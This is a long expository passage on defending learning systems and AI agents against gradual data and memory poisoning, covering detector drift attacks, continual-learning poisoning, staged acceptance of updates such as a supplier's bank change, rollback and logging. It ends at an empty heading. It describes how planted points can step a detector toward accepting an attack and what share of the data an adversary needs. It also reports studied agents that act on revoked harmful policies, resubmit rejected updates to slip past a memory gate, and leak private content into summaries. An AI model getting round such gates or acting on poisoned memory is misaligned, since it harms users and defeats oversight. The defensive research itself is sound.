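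Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far repeated updates can move a detector that learns the average of its data. The detector, which might screen requests to a web server, accepts any new point within a fixed distance r (the radius) of that average, and each accepted point moves the average a little. The adversary wants the detector to accept a particular attack that now lies outside the radius. The adversary knows the algorithm and the current average, and can add data but can't alter or delete any.

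The attacker's best strategy is to place each point exactly r from the detector's current average, in the direction of the attack. The detector accepts the point and its average shifts, so the next planted point can lie slightly further out.

### How many planted points it takes

Suppose that every new point comes from the adversary, and let D be the distance the average moves, measured in radii.

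If the detector starts with n honest points and keeps every point it receives, each new point affects the average less than the one before. The i-th planted point moves the average by about 1/(n + i) of a radius, so i planted points move it by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii in total. Moving it D radii therefore takes at least n(e^D − 1) planted points.

If the detector has a fixed window of n, each new point always gets a weight of 1/n. This is the running estimate with α = 1/n. Each planted point moves it by 1/n of a radius, so moving D radii takes nD points. For n = 1,000:

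| Distance D, in radii | Planted points, full memory | Planted points, fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,720 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,000 | 5,000 |

Full memory adds a lot of protection over long distances but hardly any over short ones, and an adversary may only need to move the detector a short distance. In recorded web traffic, Kloft and Laskov found that 20 kinds of attack lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. Full memory also makes the detector slow to follow real changes. An average of a million old observations needs a million new ones to move halfway to a new value.

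The rule for discarding old data matters less. The figures for a fixed window assume that each new point replaces an average one. If it replaces the oldest point instead, the same strategy moves the average three radii in only about 1,700 points, because the first points discarded are honest ones that held the average in place. Kloft and Laskov also tried replacing the old point most similar to the new one, which keeps the stored data varied, but the average still moved in proportion to the number of planted points. On web traffic with a window of 250, every attack succeeded by the time the adversary had replaced 35 percent of the window.

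### When the adversary controls only a share of the data

Now suppose that each new point comes from the adversary with probability ν. A planted point pushes the average forward by 1/n of a radius. An honest point pulls it back by D/n on average, where D is the distance it has already moved. The two forces balance when

ν = (1 − ν)D, or D = ν/(1 − ν).

The expected shift therefore never exceeds ν/(1 − ν) radii, where ν is the fraction of the data the adversary controls, however long the attack lasts. This limit is 0.05 radii when the adversary controls 5 percent of the data, 0.11 at 10 percent, 0.25 at 20 percent and 1 at 50 percent.

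The result depends on four assumptions:

- Each point has the same chance ν of being planted, independently of the others.
- Honest points come from a distribution that never changes, centered on the starting average.
- Every honest point lies within r of that starting average.
- The detector accepts every honest point, even after its average has moved.

For the web traffic, the formula implies that an adversary would need to control between 5.5 and 15 percent of requests, depending on the attack. For one attack with a calculated threshold of 15.2 percent, a simulated campaign failed with 14 percent of the traffic and succeeded with 16 percent.

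The limit applies to the expected shift, and the average can move further by chance. With ν at 10 percent, Kloft and Laskov's variance formula gives a long-run standard deviation of at most about 0.025 radii for a window of 1,000 and 0.08 radii for a window of 100. With the shorter window, random variation is nearly as large as the expected shift.

They call the fourth assumption artificial and replace it. Once the average has moved, some honest points fall outside the radius, and the detector refuses them, so they no longer pull it back. The remedy is to limit the share α of honest points that the detector may refuse. If refusals exceed the limit, the system reloads a safe earlier state and stops learning for a time. For honest data that are symmetric around their average, the largest expected shift is then

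(ν + α(1 − ν))/((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

With ν at 10 percent and α at 0.5 percent, the value they chose for web traffic, the limit rises only from 0.111 to 0.117 radii. They suggest holding new data for a period such as 24 hours before the detector learns from it, to leave time to estimate the refusal rate.

### Window length as a security setting

The window length n determines how soon the adversary gets close to the limit ν/(1 − ν) and how soon the agent catches up with a real change that passes its filter. The formula for the limit doesn't include n.

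| Window | Observations to follow 90% of a real change | Observations for an adversary with 10% of the data to reach 90% of its limit | Planted points to move 3 radii, if the adversary sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 230 | 260 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 2,300 | 2,560 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 23,000 | 25,600 | 30,000 |

As with the speed α of a running estimate, no choice of window favors real changes over planted ones, because all the figures grow in proportion to the window's length. Suppose the company that buys copper fittings shortens the window from 10,000 quotes to 100 to make its agent more responsive. At 40 quotes a day, an adversary who posts a tenth of the quotes then needs less than a week, instead of 21 months, to get most of its effect. The company should therefore review a change to the window as carefully as a change to who may post quotes.

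Keeping all past data only delays the same outcome. Starting from 1,000 honest points, a detector with full memory reaches 90 percent of the limit after about 11,900 observations.

### A filter can refuse the truth

Kloft and Laskov's second assumption, that honest data never change, rules out the real changes that a learning agent needs to follow. Suppose the agent estimates the price of a fitting at $100 and accepts quotes within $15 of its estimate. If the true average jumps to $130 overnight, only about one honest quote in 740 is low enough to pass, so the estimate stays near $100. But an adversary who supplied all the data could move an estimate based on a window of 1,000 quotes from $100 to $130 with 2,000 planted quotes, and the agent would accept every one.

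The filter also gives the adversary more influence just after the jump. Two hostile accounts out of 40 post 5 percent of all quotes, but because the agent now refuses almost every honest quote, they supply about 97 percent of the accepted ones. The limit on refusals would stop the learning before the accounts could exploit this, but the estimate would still be stuck at $100. An adversary who wants to keep the agent out of date could trigger the stop by sending junk. Kloft and Laskov do not analyze attacks that aim to cause false alarms. When refusals rise sharply, the agent should therefore pause and look for evidence outside the stream.

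A wider radius lets larger real changes through but also increases the damage an adversary can do. An adversary who controls 5 percent of the quotes can cause an expected shift of at most $0.79 with a radius of $15, and at most $1.58 with a radius of $30.

### Limiting total movement

The slow campaign works because the detector compares each point with an average that earlier planted points have moved. A designer can also compare that average with a fixed, trusted reference, such as the average price on paid invoices at the last review. If the agent's average moves more than a set distance from the reference, the agent stops updating it and asks for a new review.

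With a window of 1,000 quotes, noise from honest quotes moves the estimate with a standard deviation of about $0.11. A limit of $0.50 would rarely stop the agent by chance, but it would stop the two hostile accounts before they moved the estimate by $0.79. A limit of $1 would usually not stop them at all. However, the $0.50 limit would also require a review when the real price changes by half a percent.

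The limit should apply to the net distance from the reference. If the agent instead added up every movement in either direction, ordinary noise would soon reach the limit.

The protection also depends on how the reviewer updates the reference. Suppose a reviewer checks every month that the estimate has moved by less than $0.50, then adopts the new estimate as the next reference. An adversary who controls enough of the data could move the estimate by almost $0.50 a month, or almost $6 a year, without breaking the rule. The reviewer should move the reference only when evidence from outside the stream supports the new price.

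Another safeguard is to run a fast and a slow estimate side by side. When prices drift steadily, an estimate with a window of n lags by about n observations. Two estimates with windows of 100 and 10,000 quotes therefore differ by how far prices drift over 9,900 quotes, or about eight months. If the agent raises an alarm when they differ by $1, it detects any steady drift faster than $1 in eight months.

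Ordinary inflation of 2 percent a year would also set off this alarm. An adversary who moves the estimate more slowly than $1 in eight months avoids it, so the pair of estimates limits the speed of a campaign but not its total effect. The agent therefore still needs the fixed reference. A company might still use the fast estimate to decide when to ask for new quotes and the slow one to check the price in a yearly contract.

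### An early test on a neural network

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tests a gradual attack on a neural network that monitors industrial equipment. The network is an autoencoder, which compresses sensor readings and then reconstructs them, and it raises an alert when the reconstruction is poor. The operators retrain it regularly, using only data that raised no alert.

In their scenario, an adversary controls a sensor and knows everything about the network, including when it retrains. The adversary might want to report a low water level while a tank overflows. It feeds in readings that move step by step toward the false value, so that the network learns to accept them.

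The two methods devised for generating such readings hid the final attack on some data, but only for a few types and sizes of attack. On SWaT, a widely used dataset from a water treatment test plant, the network withstood all ten relevant attacks. Physical laws tie the sensors' readings together, which may make a false reading harder to disguise. The result is encouraging but old, and better methods than the two tried in 2020 might still succeed.

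### Which attacks on model weights a learner can survive

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study when a model that keeps training can still approach the right answer despite planted data. The model learns from a sequence of T batches of data, called tasks. After each task, training updates the weights to fit the new data without moving them too far from their previous values. A *regularizer* sets the penalty for moving the weights, which can be larger for some weights than for others.

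With a single weight, the rule becomes

new weight = c × old weight + (1 − c) × value that fits the new task,

where c is between 0 and 1 and grows with the penalty. This is a running estimate again, with α = 1 − c.

The adversary knows the model's current weights and the data for the current task. Hu and Duan classify attacks in three ways.

- *Frequency.* A frequent attack poisons a fixed proportion of all tasks. An infrequent one poisons a limited number, however many tasks there are.
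- *Size.* An attack is unbounded if the average squared size of its changes to the data can grow at least in proportion to T. It is bounded if the size grows more slowly than T.
- *Pattern.* A shifted attack pushes the data in a consistent direction. A non-shifted one adds noise that averages out to zero.

An attack counts as defensible here if the model's *excess risk*, its extra error compared with the best possible model for all the tasks, provably shrinks to zero as tasks accumulate.

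| Frequency | Size | Pattern | Can a regularizer guarantee success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Yes, if the learner also checks for attacks |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Yes |

The proof for frequent shifted attacks needs only one weight. Suppose the right value is w* and the adversary adds the same amount Δ to the data of every task. After T tasks, the model's expected error is

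Δ + (c₁ × c₂ × … × c_T) × (w₀ − w* − Δ),

where w₀ is the starting weight. If the product of the c's shrinks to zero, the model forgets its starting point and its error becomes Δ. If the product doesn't shrink to zero, part of the original error remains forever, even when nobody attacks. So a penalty strong enough to keep the false shift out also keeps out the correction that the model needs.

Data shifted by Δ in every task look exactly like honest data from a world where the right value is w* + Δ. Hu and Duan call this an "identifiability crisis", and it is the general limit on telling real changes from planted ones.

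The reason is different for frequent, unbounded noise. Averaging over T tasks reduces the variance of the noise by at most a factor of T. If the adversary increases the variance in proportion to T, the variance after averaging never falls below a fixed level, however many tasks are included.

The negative results cover only learners that follow this update rule, and the examples in the proof poison every task, so the results are narrower than the word "indefensible" suggests. If an adversary poisoned only a tenth of the tasks, a learner that kept a separate estimate from each task could use the median of those estimates. This would leave a small error, whose size the adversary couldn't choose.

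Hu and Duan design a stronger regularizer for frequent, bounded noise. A clever adversary concentrates its noise in the directions where the honest data give the least information about the right weights, because the same noise does the most damage there. The regularizer restrains the model's updates more in those directions. In a simulation with eight weights, where each task's data gave very little information about one direction, the model's error fell faster than with a standard regularizer.

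### Comparing consecutive updates

When attacks are infrequent, an unusually large update may come from a poisoned task damaging a good model or from an honest task repairing a damaged one, so the learner can't tell from size alone which updates to reject. Hu and Duan's *task-to-task verification* avoids this ambiguity by combining the last two updates so that the effect of everything earlier cancels out.

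With one weight and a constant c, the score is

(latest update) − c × (previous update) = (1 − c) × (latest task's value − previous task's value).

It compares the last two tasks with each other and does not depend on where the model was before them.

Suppose c = 0.9, the right value is 10, and earlier attacks have pushed the model to 30. Two clean tasks arrive, then a poisoned one.

| Task | Value that fits it | Update | New weight | Score |
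|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10 | −2.0 | 28.0 | – |
| Honest | 10 | −1.8 | 26.2 | 0 |
| Poisoned | 40 | +1.38 | 27.58 | 3.0 |

The poisoned task causes the smallest update of the three, so a check on update size would be more likely to reject the honest ones. The score is zero for the two honest tasks and jumps when the poisoned one arrives. Because the score alone doesn't show which of the last two tasks was poisoned, the system discards both.

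Hu and Duan prove that, with a suitable alarm threshold, the excess risk is on the order of K²/T when K of T tasks are poisoned. If K doubles, the learner needs about four times as many tasks for the same guarantee. The proof applies to linear models in which the adversary alters only the labels. It also assumes that all tasks share the same fixed right answer, so it does not guarantee that the learner will accept a real change.

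If the right value itself moved from 10 to 40 in the one-weight example, the score would again be 3.0, and the system would discard the last old task and the first new one. It would then restart the comparison, find that the next two tasks both gave 40, and accept them. The learner would lose two tasks and adapt to the real change after a short delay. But the system would also accept a planted shift that lasted as long.

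A gradual campaign wouldn't cause even that delay. If each poisoned task raises the value by 0.5, the score is 0.05 each time, and 60 tasks raise the value from 10 to 40. This attack is frequent and shifted, so Hu and Duan's guarantee doesn't cover it. A designer who wants protection against it should also use a fixed set of trusted questions to compare the model with the last version that people reviewed.

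Their experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small labeled images. They split each into 100 tasks of 500 training images and poisoned ten of the tasks with shifted data. On CIFAR-100 they trained only the last layer of an existing vision model, and on CIFAR-10 they trained a small network from scratch. The system raised an alarm when the score exceeded 2.5 times the average of the previous five scores. It caught all the attacks in both settings, and on CIFAR-100 accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model. Without the check, the attacks on CIFAR-100 were hard to detect from test accuracy.

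The attacks Hu and Duan tested on CIFAR-100 were easy to spot in one respect, because they added 10 to all 768 numbers that described each image. The researchers also assigned images to tasks at random, so the system had no real changes to reject by mistake.

The exact method requires storing about 3p² numbers for a model with p weights, or three trillion for a model with only a million weights. For their experiments, Hu and Duan used an approximation whose storage grows in proportion to p. They left large networks to future work.

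### Damage from a single poisoned task

An infrequent attack can still do lasting damage if the learner has no such check. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) gave an adversary access to the data for one task, but not to the model or any other task. The attack only blurred images, and the learners kept no examples from earlier tasks.

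In one test, a network learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes each. The adversary blurred all the training images of one class in the third task. Pawlak and colleagues compared the network's results with those of a network that trained on all ten classes at once.

| Final accuracy on | One task at a time, clean | One task at a time, poisoned | All at once, clean | All at once, poisoned |
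|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier tasks | 62% | 44% | 93% | 94% |
| The poisoned task | 50% | 42% | 94% | 46% |
| Later tasks | 64% | 50% | 92% | 93% |

The damage stayed within the poisoned task when the network trained on everything at once, but it spread to tasks the adversary had never touched when the network learned one task at a time. The blurred images made up 10 percent of all the training data but half of the data in the round that contained them. A designer should therefore estimate the contamination rate for each round of training, since a low average over the year can hide a round in which most of the data is false.

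The attack was much weaker when the adversary corrupted only 80 percent of the images in the affected classes. A simple precaution may therefore be to prevent any one supplier from providing all the examples of a class in a single round.

Holding the model's outputs closer to those of its earlier version did not reduce the damage overall. When Pawlak and colleagues made that constraint ten times as strong, the accuracy loss on later tasks fell from 12.6 to 7.4 points, but the loss on earlier tasks rose from 3.1 to 7.1.

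The learner usually tests a newly trained model on held-out new data, but this can miss the problem because those data contain the same corruption. Accuracy on them looks reasonable even though accuracy on clean images has fallen. Even a test on clean images may come too early to reveal the learning blockers that Kluss and Bunzel describe.

Pawlak and colleagues propose a check that examines what happens inside the network.

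1. Save a copy of the model before training on the new task.
2. After training, run the task's data through both versions.
3. At each layer, measure how far the average internal response has moved, and add up these distances from the first layer to the last.
4. Flag the task if the total rises more steeply than it did for an early task that the designer trusts.

They call these differences *task vectors*. To set the threshold, they trained on the trusted task several times from different random starting points and tried various ways of summarizing the results.

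| Threshold, from the trusted task | Clean tasks flagged | Fully blurred tasks caught | Half-blurred tasks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value | 2% | 80% | 60% |
| 90th percentile | 2% | 85% | 70% |
| 75th percentile | 20% | 95% | 80% |

The percentages fit a test with about 45 clean and 20 poisoned tasks, so the 2 percent is one false alarm. How likely an alarm is to be correct also depends on how common poisoning is. If one task in 100 is half-blurred and the rest are clean, the 90th percentile threshold produces about three false alarms for every true one.

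All the clean tasks in this test contained ordinary, sharp images. If the company using the network switched to cheaper cameras that produced blurred images, the network would need blurred training images, but the check would probably flag them. The attack did harm only because the images the network had to recognize were still sharp. To know whether a flagged task is poisoned, someone has to look at images from the place where the system is used.

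### Stored examples and labeled falsehoods

Stored examples can act as the trusted reference for a network. When Pawlak and colleagues let the learner keep 2,000 examples and train on them along with each new task, the damage no longer spread to earlier or later tasks. They point out that this assumes every stored example is clean, which a real learner can't take for granted.

Hu and Duan found that a method that relied on stored examples did better than a standard regularizer when ten tasks in 100 were poisoned, but considerably worse when the adversary added noise to every task. Old examples can also make it harder for the model to adapt to a real change, so someone has to replace the outdated ones.

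If a designer is unsure whether a document is true, labeling it as doubtful before training on it is not a reliable way to keep a false claim out of the weights. Mayne and colleagues (2026) call this problem "negation neglect". They trained models on documents labeled as false, and the models still came to believe the claims in them.

The same label is more useful in a memory store, where software outside the model can enforce it. Doubtful documents should therefore stay there, with their source and status attached, until the agent has enough evidence to train on them. If designers train a model on labeled falsehoods, perhaps to teach it to recognize them, they should then test it on the claims without repeating the label.

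## Accepting a change in stages and undoing a bad one

An agent can make limited use of a doubtful update while it looks for more evidence. It keeps the update separate from its settled beliefs and takes no action based on it that would be hard to undo.

| Stage | What the agent does | What ends the stage | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Stores the update separately, with its source, date and a deadline | The agent has worked out what the update would change | Almost none if the old belief still works |
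| Compare | Keeps the old and new beliefs side by side and records what each predicts | Outcomes clearly favor one of them | The wait for an outcome on which they disagree |
| Try | Acts on the new belief only where it can undo the action | The next useful action would be hard to undo | The benefit of the actions it can't take yet |
| Confirm | Checks through a channel that the adversary is unlikely to control | The answer arrives | Minutes for a phone call, weeks for a field test |
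| Decide | Promotes the update, discards it or extends the trial | The agent records its reason | Another round if it extends |

The order can change. If a phone call would settle the matter in ten minutes, the agent should start with the call.

The agent can use likelihood ratios to decide how long to compare the old and new beliefs. In the copper fittings example, if the average price has risen from $100 to $105, each test purchase adds an average of 0.5 to the logarithm of the new belief's odds, as in CUSUM. Raising those odds from 1:10 to 50:1 takes ln(500), or 6.2, so the agent needs about 12 purchases that the adversary can't fake. If both beliefs predict badly, the agent should look for a third explanation instead of promoting the less bad one.

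Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *MemTX*, a memory system with stages of this kind. A new record starts as tentative and becomes committed after checks on its evidence, its dates, the records it came from and its conflicts with other records. Some committed records can then qualify as safe to act on. Software outside the model blocks irreversible actions, such as refunds, while tentative records are pending. In 24 simulated refund episodes, MemTX was the only one of nine methods that never took an irreversible action on a wrong value with any of the five language models tested.

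Two of MemTX's rules suit short tasks better than a trial lasting weeks. A pending record can block an irreversible action even if the action doesn't depend on it, so one unconfirmed email could hold up payments to every supplier. A designer would have to limit the block to actions that use the doubtful record. MemTX also rejects a new value if its source ranks below the old value's source, so true corrections from low-ranked sources need a separate way to be confirmed.

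The system also failed when the agent worked around it. When the agent copied private content into a shared summary without declaring its source, every method failed every test case. In other cases, MemTX correctly rejected an outdated update, but the agent resubmitted it in a new transaction, where it no longer counted as late.

*MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a separate system with a similar name, checks that an update matches its source by requiring the words of the new value to appear in the cited passage in the same order. In a test, this check accepted all 60 genuine updates and rejected all 179 altered ones, which had an added "not", substituted words or a changed word order. It catches an agent's misreading of an email, but it accepts a false account number from a thief's email because the number does appear there.

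MemTxn settles conflicts in favor of the newest version. In one test question, an earlier memory lists the French film director Cédric Klapisch as a citizen of France, and a later one lists him as a citizen of Malaysia. MemTxn answers Malaysia, which counts as correct because the benchmark defines the latest claim as true. MemTxn would also accept a planted update if it were the newest version.

### A supplier's new bank details

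Suppose emails from a company's electricity supplier give a new bank account, and a $50,000 payment is due in ten days. Using the earlier figures, the emails alone give a 9 percent chance that the change is real, but the agent needs a 98 percent chance before it sends the full amount.

| Day | New evidence | Probability of a real change | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Emails from the supplier's mailbox | 9% | Tell the user, draft a payment, keep using the old account |
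| 1 | The supplier confirms by phone, on a number already on file | 91% | Pay neither account and ask the bank who owns the new one |
| 2 | The bank names the supplier as the owner | 99.5% | Send $100 to the new account |
| 4 | The supplier confirms by phone that the $100 arrived | Higher still | Pay the rest and retire the old account |

The phone call is a second channel and multiplies the odds by 100, as before. The bank's answer multiplies them by 20 if one thief in 20 can open an account in the supplier's name. The 98 percent bar doesn't require the $100 payment, but the payment costs little and also catches a mistyped number.

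The company has to make the call itself, because a reply to the email would go to whoever controls the mailbox and an incoming call may come from the thief. The FBI attributed more than $30 million of businesses' losses in 2025 to AI-generated emails and cloned voices, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. A familiar voice is therefore weak evidence unless the company dialed a number it already trusted.

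If a payment falls due before anyone can call, paying the old account is the better choice. If the change is real, the old bank will probably return the money or pass it on, and the company loses a few days. After the call, with a 91 percent chance that the change is real, waiting costs about $33 a day in late fees and staff time, still far less than the expected loss from paying the new account in full.

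If the supplier denies the change, the agent discards the update and warns the supplier that its mailbox may be compromised. The agent should also reopen other recent updates from that mailbox, since a thief is now much more likely to control it.

Both sets of details need an end date. The new ones lapse after, say, 30 days without confirmation, and the agent keeps a record of the refusal so that the next email doesn't restart the process. The old account lapses for outgoing payments once the supplier confirms the $100, but it stays in the log in case the company has to restore it.

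Software should enforce these dates, because a summary can omit them. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with payment instructions valid only through June 30. The agent stores the instructions without the date, and on July 13 it pays an invoice into an obsolete account.

A payment is a poor choice for an experiment because the money may not be recoverable. The FBI puts 2025 losses from business email compromise, the type of fraud in this example, at $3 billion. Its recovery team froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion in attempted thefts it handled that year, or 58 percent, according to Security Point Break (2026). Even if the company were sure to recover 58 percent of a stolen $50,000, it would lose $21,000, and the confidence it needs before paying would fall only from 98 to about 95 percent.

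### When waiting helps

Waiting changes the odds only if a true claim and a false one would leave different traces. Suppose that suppliers discover half of all hijacked mailboxes within a month and warn their customers. A month without a warning then doubles the odds that the change is real, from 1:10 to 1:5. If the same holds every month, the agent needs nine months without a warning to pass 50:1. The phone call takes ten minutes and shifts the logarithm of the odds by more than half as much as those nine months do.

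An agent can also act in ways that would reveal traces of a real change. Suppose 60 percent of suppliers that change banks close the old account within a month, and that a payment to an unchanged account bounces once in 1,000 times. If a payment to the old account bounces, the odds that the supplier has changed banks rise 600-fold. If the payment goes through, the odds fall to 40 percent of their previous value. But a bounced payment doesn't show that the new account number is right, because a thief who had heard about the closure could have sent a false one.

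Some claims can only be checked by a deliberate test. Suppose an agent receives a message that a valve is safe at a higher pressure. A year of operation at the old pressure is no evidence either way. Extending the trial would only postpone the decision, so the agent should ask for a test or discard the claim.

### The patient adversary

An adversary can outlast a trial that ends after a fixed time. If the agent promotes every claim that goes 30 days without contradiction, a thief who has taken over a mailbox only needs to keep it for 30 days without attracting attention. The agent should therefore never promote an update just because time has passed.

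The thief gains much less by waiting when promotion requires an independent check. But the thief can use the wait to attack the second channel, so a long trial is also a risk. If the chance of losing control of the phone line is 1 percent each month, the chance of losing it within a year is about 11 percent. This is a reason to let unconfirmed claims lapse instead of repeatedly extending them. The thief also risks discovery while waiting. If suppliers discover half of the remaining hijacked mailboxes each month, only one thief in eight still has access after three months.

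Staging works worst against an adversary who behaves honestly throughout the trial. A seller might deliver a hundred small orders at the quoted price, then take payment for a large one and deliver nothing. The small orders can't reveal this plan because the seller cheats only on the large one. In this case, the objection that staging only delays the attack is largely right. Even after the trial, the company has to cap what it can lose on any one order and stay able to undo whatever can be undone.

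### What an agent can take back

*Revisable by Design* (2026) holds that an agent can always roll back its beliefs by cutting its context, the text it is working from, but can undo its effects on the world only as far as its actions were reversible. Saved memories fall between the two, because the agent may have copied them elsewhere or acted on them.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly:

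- Someone recorded the earlier state in full.
- The agent can write that state back without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A backup may restore a private file, but it can't unsend an email to a customer. When an action can't be reversed exactly, the agent can sometimes take a compensating action, such as asking for a refund. *POLAR* (2026) describes systems that plan compensating actions in advance and run them in reverse order when a task fails, an idea from 1980s database research.

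Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes by how well an agent can undo them, and put any action they don't recognize in the most restrictive class. The sorting takes judgment. When one of them reviewed 148 of the draft ratings with help from an AI, only 75 matched.

Restoring a backup can also destroy good work. In tests on text files, Waghmare and Sufi let a second writer edit a file after the agent had changed it. Restoring the saved copy removed the second writer's edits along with the agent's. A method that compared the versions undid only the agent's edits when the two writers had changed separate paragraphs, but it left overlapping edits unresolved.

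Undoing too little may leave a mixture of old and new entries, because one memory update can alter several entries in the database. In Cui and colleagues' hardest tests, MemTxn restored the complete set of active memories every time after a fault, while reversing a single entry failed in all 136 runs with two of the four types of fault. MemTxn needs an intact snapshot and a separate way to detect the fault. If nobody notices a planted memory for a month, restoring the old snapshot would also discard a month of true updates, so the agent has to remove the planted memory and whatever depends on it instead.

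### Memories built on a bad memory

An agent may have used a false bank account in a supplier profile, a payment plan and a summary of the month's work. Deleting the original note leaves all three in place. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, propose a repair in this order:

1. Follow the recorded links from the bad item to everything the agent derived from it.
2. Take all of those items out of use at once.
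3. Rebuild the ones that still have enough valid support.
4. Return a rebuilt item to use only if it passes its tests and everything it relies on has also passed.

In a comparison, six existing memory systems left between 70 and 94 percent of the affected items in use. The new method left none when it had complete records of which items depended on which, but it could rebuild only part of what it withdrew. In a test with software tools, it restored 45 percent of the repairable items after a correction and 22 percent after a deletion.

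The method depends heavily on those records. When the researchers removed 1 percent of the links at random, 18 percent of the affected items stayed in use. When they removed 5 percent, 62 percent did. These results are close to what we would expect if each item depended on a chain of about 19 links and stayed in use whenever any of them was missing.

Without such links, an agent has to search its own memory for the damage. Chen and colleagues' MemSecBench measured how well agents do this, using 310 cases and 24 combinations of agent, memory system and language model. On average, planted content stayed in memory in 84 percent of cases and caused the intended harm in 50 percent. The researchers then asked each agent with a poisoned memory to repair it, without naming the false content.

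The agents removed or neutralized the planted content 86 percent of the time, but they kept all the required good memories only 63 percent of the time. They did both in 56 percent of cases. An auditor who checked only for the planted content would miss most of the failures in the other 44 percent.

The results also varied widely between agents. With GPT-5.5 and the memory system A-MEM, the repair succeeded in 93 percent of cases on the agent OpenClaw and in 24 percent on Hermes. Each case ran only once per combination. A language model did most of the scoring, and it agreed with human judges about 91 percent of the time.

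### Revoked records that still guide the agent

Many memory systems mark an outdated record as revoked instead of deleting it, which keeps the history available for an audit. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, September 2026) tested whether five such systems act on the mark. Each system was given a revoked policy that allowed a harmful action and a current policy that forbade it, and an agent then had to choose between them. The test covered nine scenarios and nine language models, with ten trials of each pairing.

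Graphiti with default settings and mem0 with its default filter off each returned both policies. In both setups, the revoked policy always ranked first, and the agents took the harmful action in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43 percent. An instruction to ignore outdated facts lowered this only to 37 percent, because nothing in the text showed which policy was outdated. Removing revoked records before the model saw them lowered it to zero.

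A filter can exclude a revoked record only if the record is marked as revoked. When the researchers supplied the policy change as ordinary text, mem0, langmem and cognee recorded the revocation in none of the nine scenarios. Graphiti recorded it in four and Zep in six, but Zep didn't show the mark to the application. The permission to revoke also needs protection, because an adversary who can mark a true record as revoked can make the agent forget it.

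An agent's own notes can bring back a revoked belief. In a further test on Graphiti, an agent acted on the revoked policy and saved its decision as a new, current record. Even with the filter on, later agents took the harmful action in 72 to 83 percent of runs. The rate was 8 to 13 percent when the decision went through Graphiti's normal intake, which discarded most such notes. Without the filter, having a second agent review the decision didn't help. When the first agent had chosen the harmful action, the reviewer, which read the same memory, agreed 96 percent of the time.

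### Repairing a memory or reading the source again

An agent can avoid much of this repair work by keeping the original documents and rereading them when needed. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, October 2026) compared rereading the current documents with using a rebuilt or repaired memory. In tests on public intensive-care records, two small language models had to list patients' medications after a document was revoked or replaced.

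Repairing only the affected memories used a tenth to a fifth as many tokens at the revision step as rebuilding everything. But the agent also used tokens to create the memory and load it for each task. On 20 patients set aside for the final test, the whole process used 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens as rereading the short records.

With records of about 10,000 tokens, memory became cheaper than rereading everything after 2 to 14 uses, partly because the system had cut off some of the extracted facts. Rereading only the documents relevant to the task was cheapest at every length.

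No method listed a revoked drug in any of 288 tests. When one prescription's strength changed, both models gave the new value for all 13 patients after rereading, but for only 8 or 9 after a rebuild or repair. In every miss, the update had reached the memory and the new value was in the text the model received, but the model left it out. Rereading also led the models to omit other drugs more often. When success required both giving the new value and keeping every other drug, the differences were small enough to be chance, and none of the four main tests in a follow-up was statistically significant.

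Chu's study did not include an adversary. If an adversary controls the source, the agent will pick up the latest falsehood when it rereads. The agent should therefore keep a dated copy of what it read, so that an auditor can see whether the document changed or the agent's memory of it did.

### What to log

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, treats each stored item as a record that includes its authority, scope, origin, time and a way to undo it. The log for an agent that accepts changes in stages should contain at least the following:

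| What to record | What it allows |
|---|---|
| A copy of the original message, with its channel and arrival time | Checking the agent's reading of it, and finding everything else from that channel |
| The old value, the new value, the current stage and the deadlines | Restoring the old belief, and letting an unconfirmed one lapse |
| Every stored item that went into a new one | Withdrawing whatever depends on a bad record |
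| Each check, its result and who approved the change | Finding other updates that relied on the same faulty check |
| Every action that used the update, with recipient and amount | Reversing the action, offsetting it or warning the people affected |
| A saved copy of the weights before each round of training, and the exact data used | Returning to the earlier model and training again without the bad data |

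The agent should write to this log but have no means of editing it.

Even with a complete log, a company can't recover money that a thief has moved on, or take back a message that a customer has read. It can restore the agent's weights if someone saved a copy before the false data went in, but it then has to repeat all the later training without those data. If the false data arrived ten weekly rounds ago, the company has to repeat ten rounds.

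Without a saved copy, the company can retrain from scratch or try to suppress what the model learned. Zhao and colleagues tested suppression on a small trained add-on to a language model. The default method scored 86 out of 100 on their measure of how fully the unwanted material was removed. Full retraining scored 92 but took about eight times the computation. Repairing only the weights left 83 percent of later actions using outdated information, because the agent's summaries and saved procedures still contained it. Repairing only those stored items fixed this but left almost all of the unwanted material in the weights.

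## Testing an agent on real changes and planted ones

Some losses can't be undone, so before a company relies on an agent, it should find out how often the agent makes each kind of mistake. The company should test the *gate*, the rule that determines whether the agent accepts, holds or refuses a proposed update.

A gate that refuses every update gets a perfect score on attacks. Gao and colleagues included one as a control, and it blocked every planted memory and every honest one. The agent was right on 2.2 percent of the tasks that depended on a legitimate update. A gate that accepts everything would also get a perfect score if the test contained only real changes, so the designer has to measure how often the gate accepts planted updates and how often it rejects real ones, on the same agent with the same settings.

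Differences in settings between runs can distort a comparison. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the study attributed a 4.4-point loss of accuracy to a memory filter. The runs with the filter had also used a different language model, which accounted for 2.9 of those points, and the other 1.5 could have been due to chance.

### Eight kinds of update

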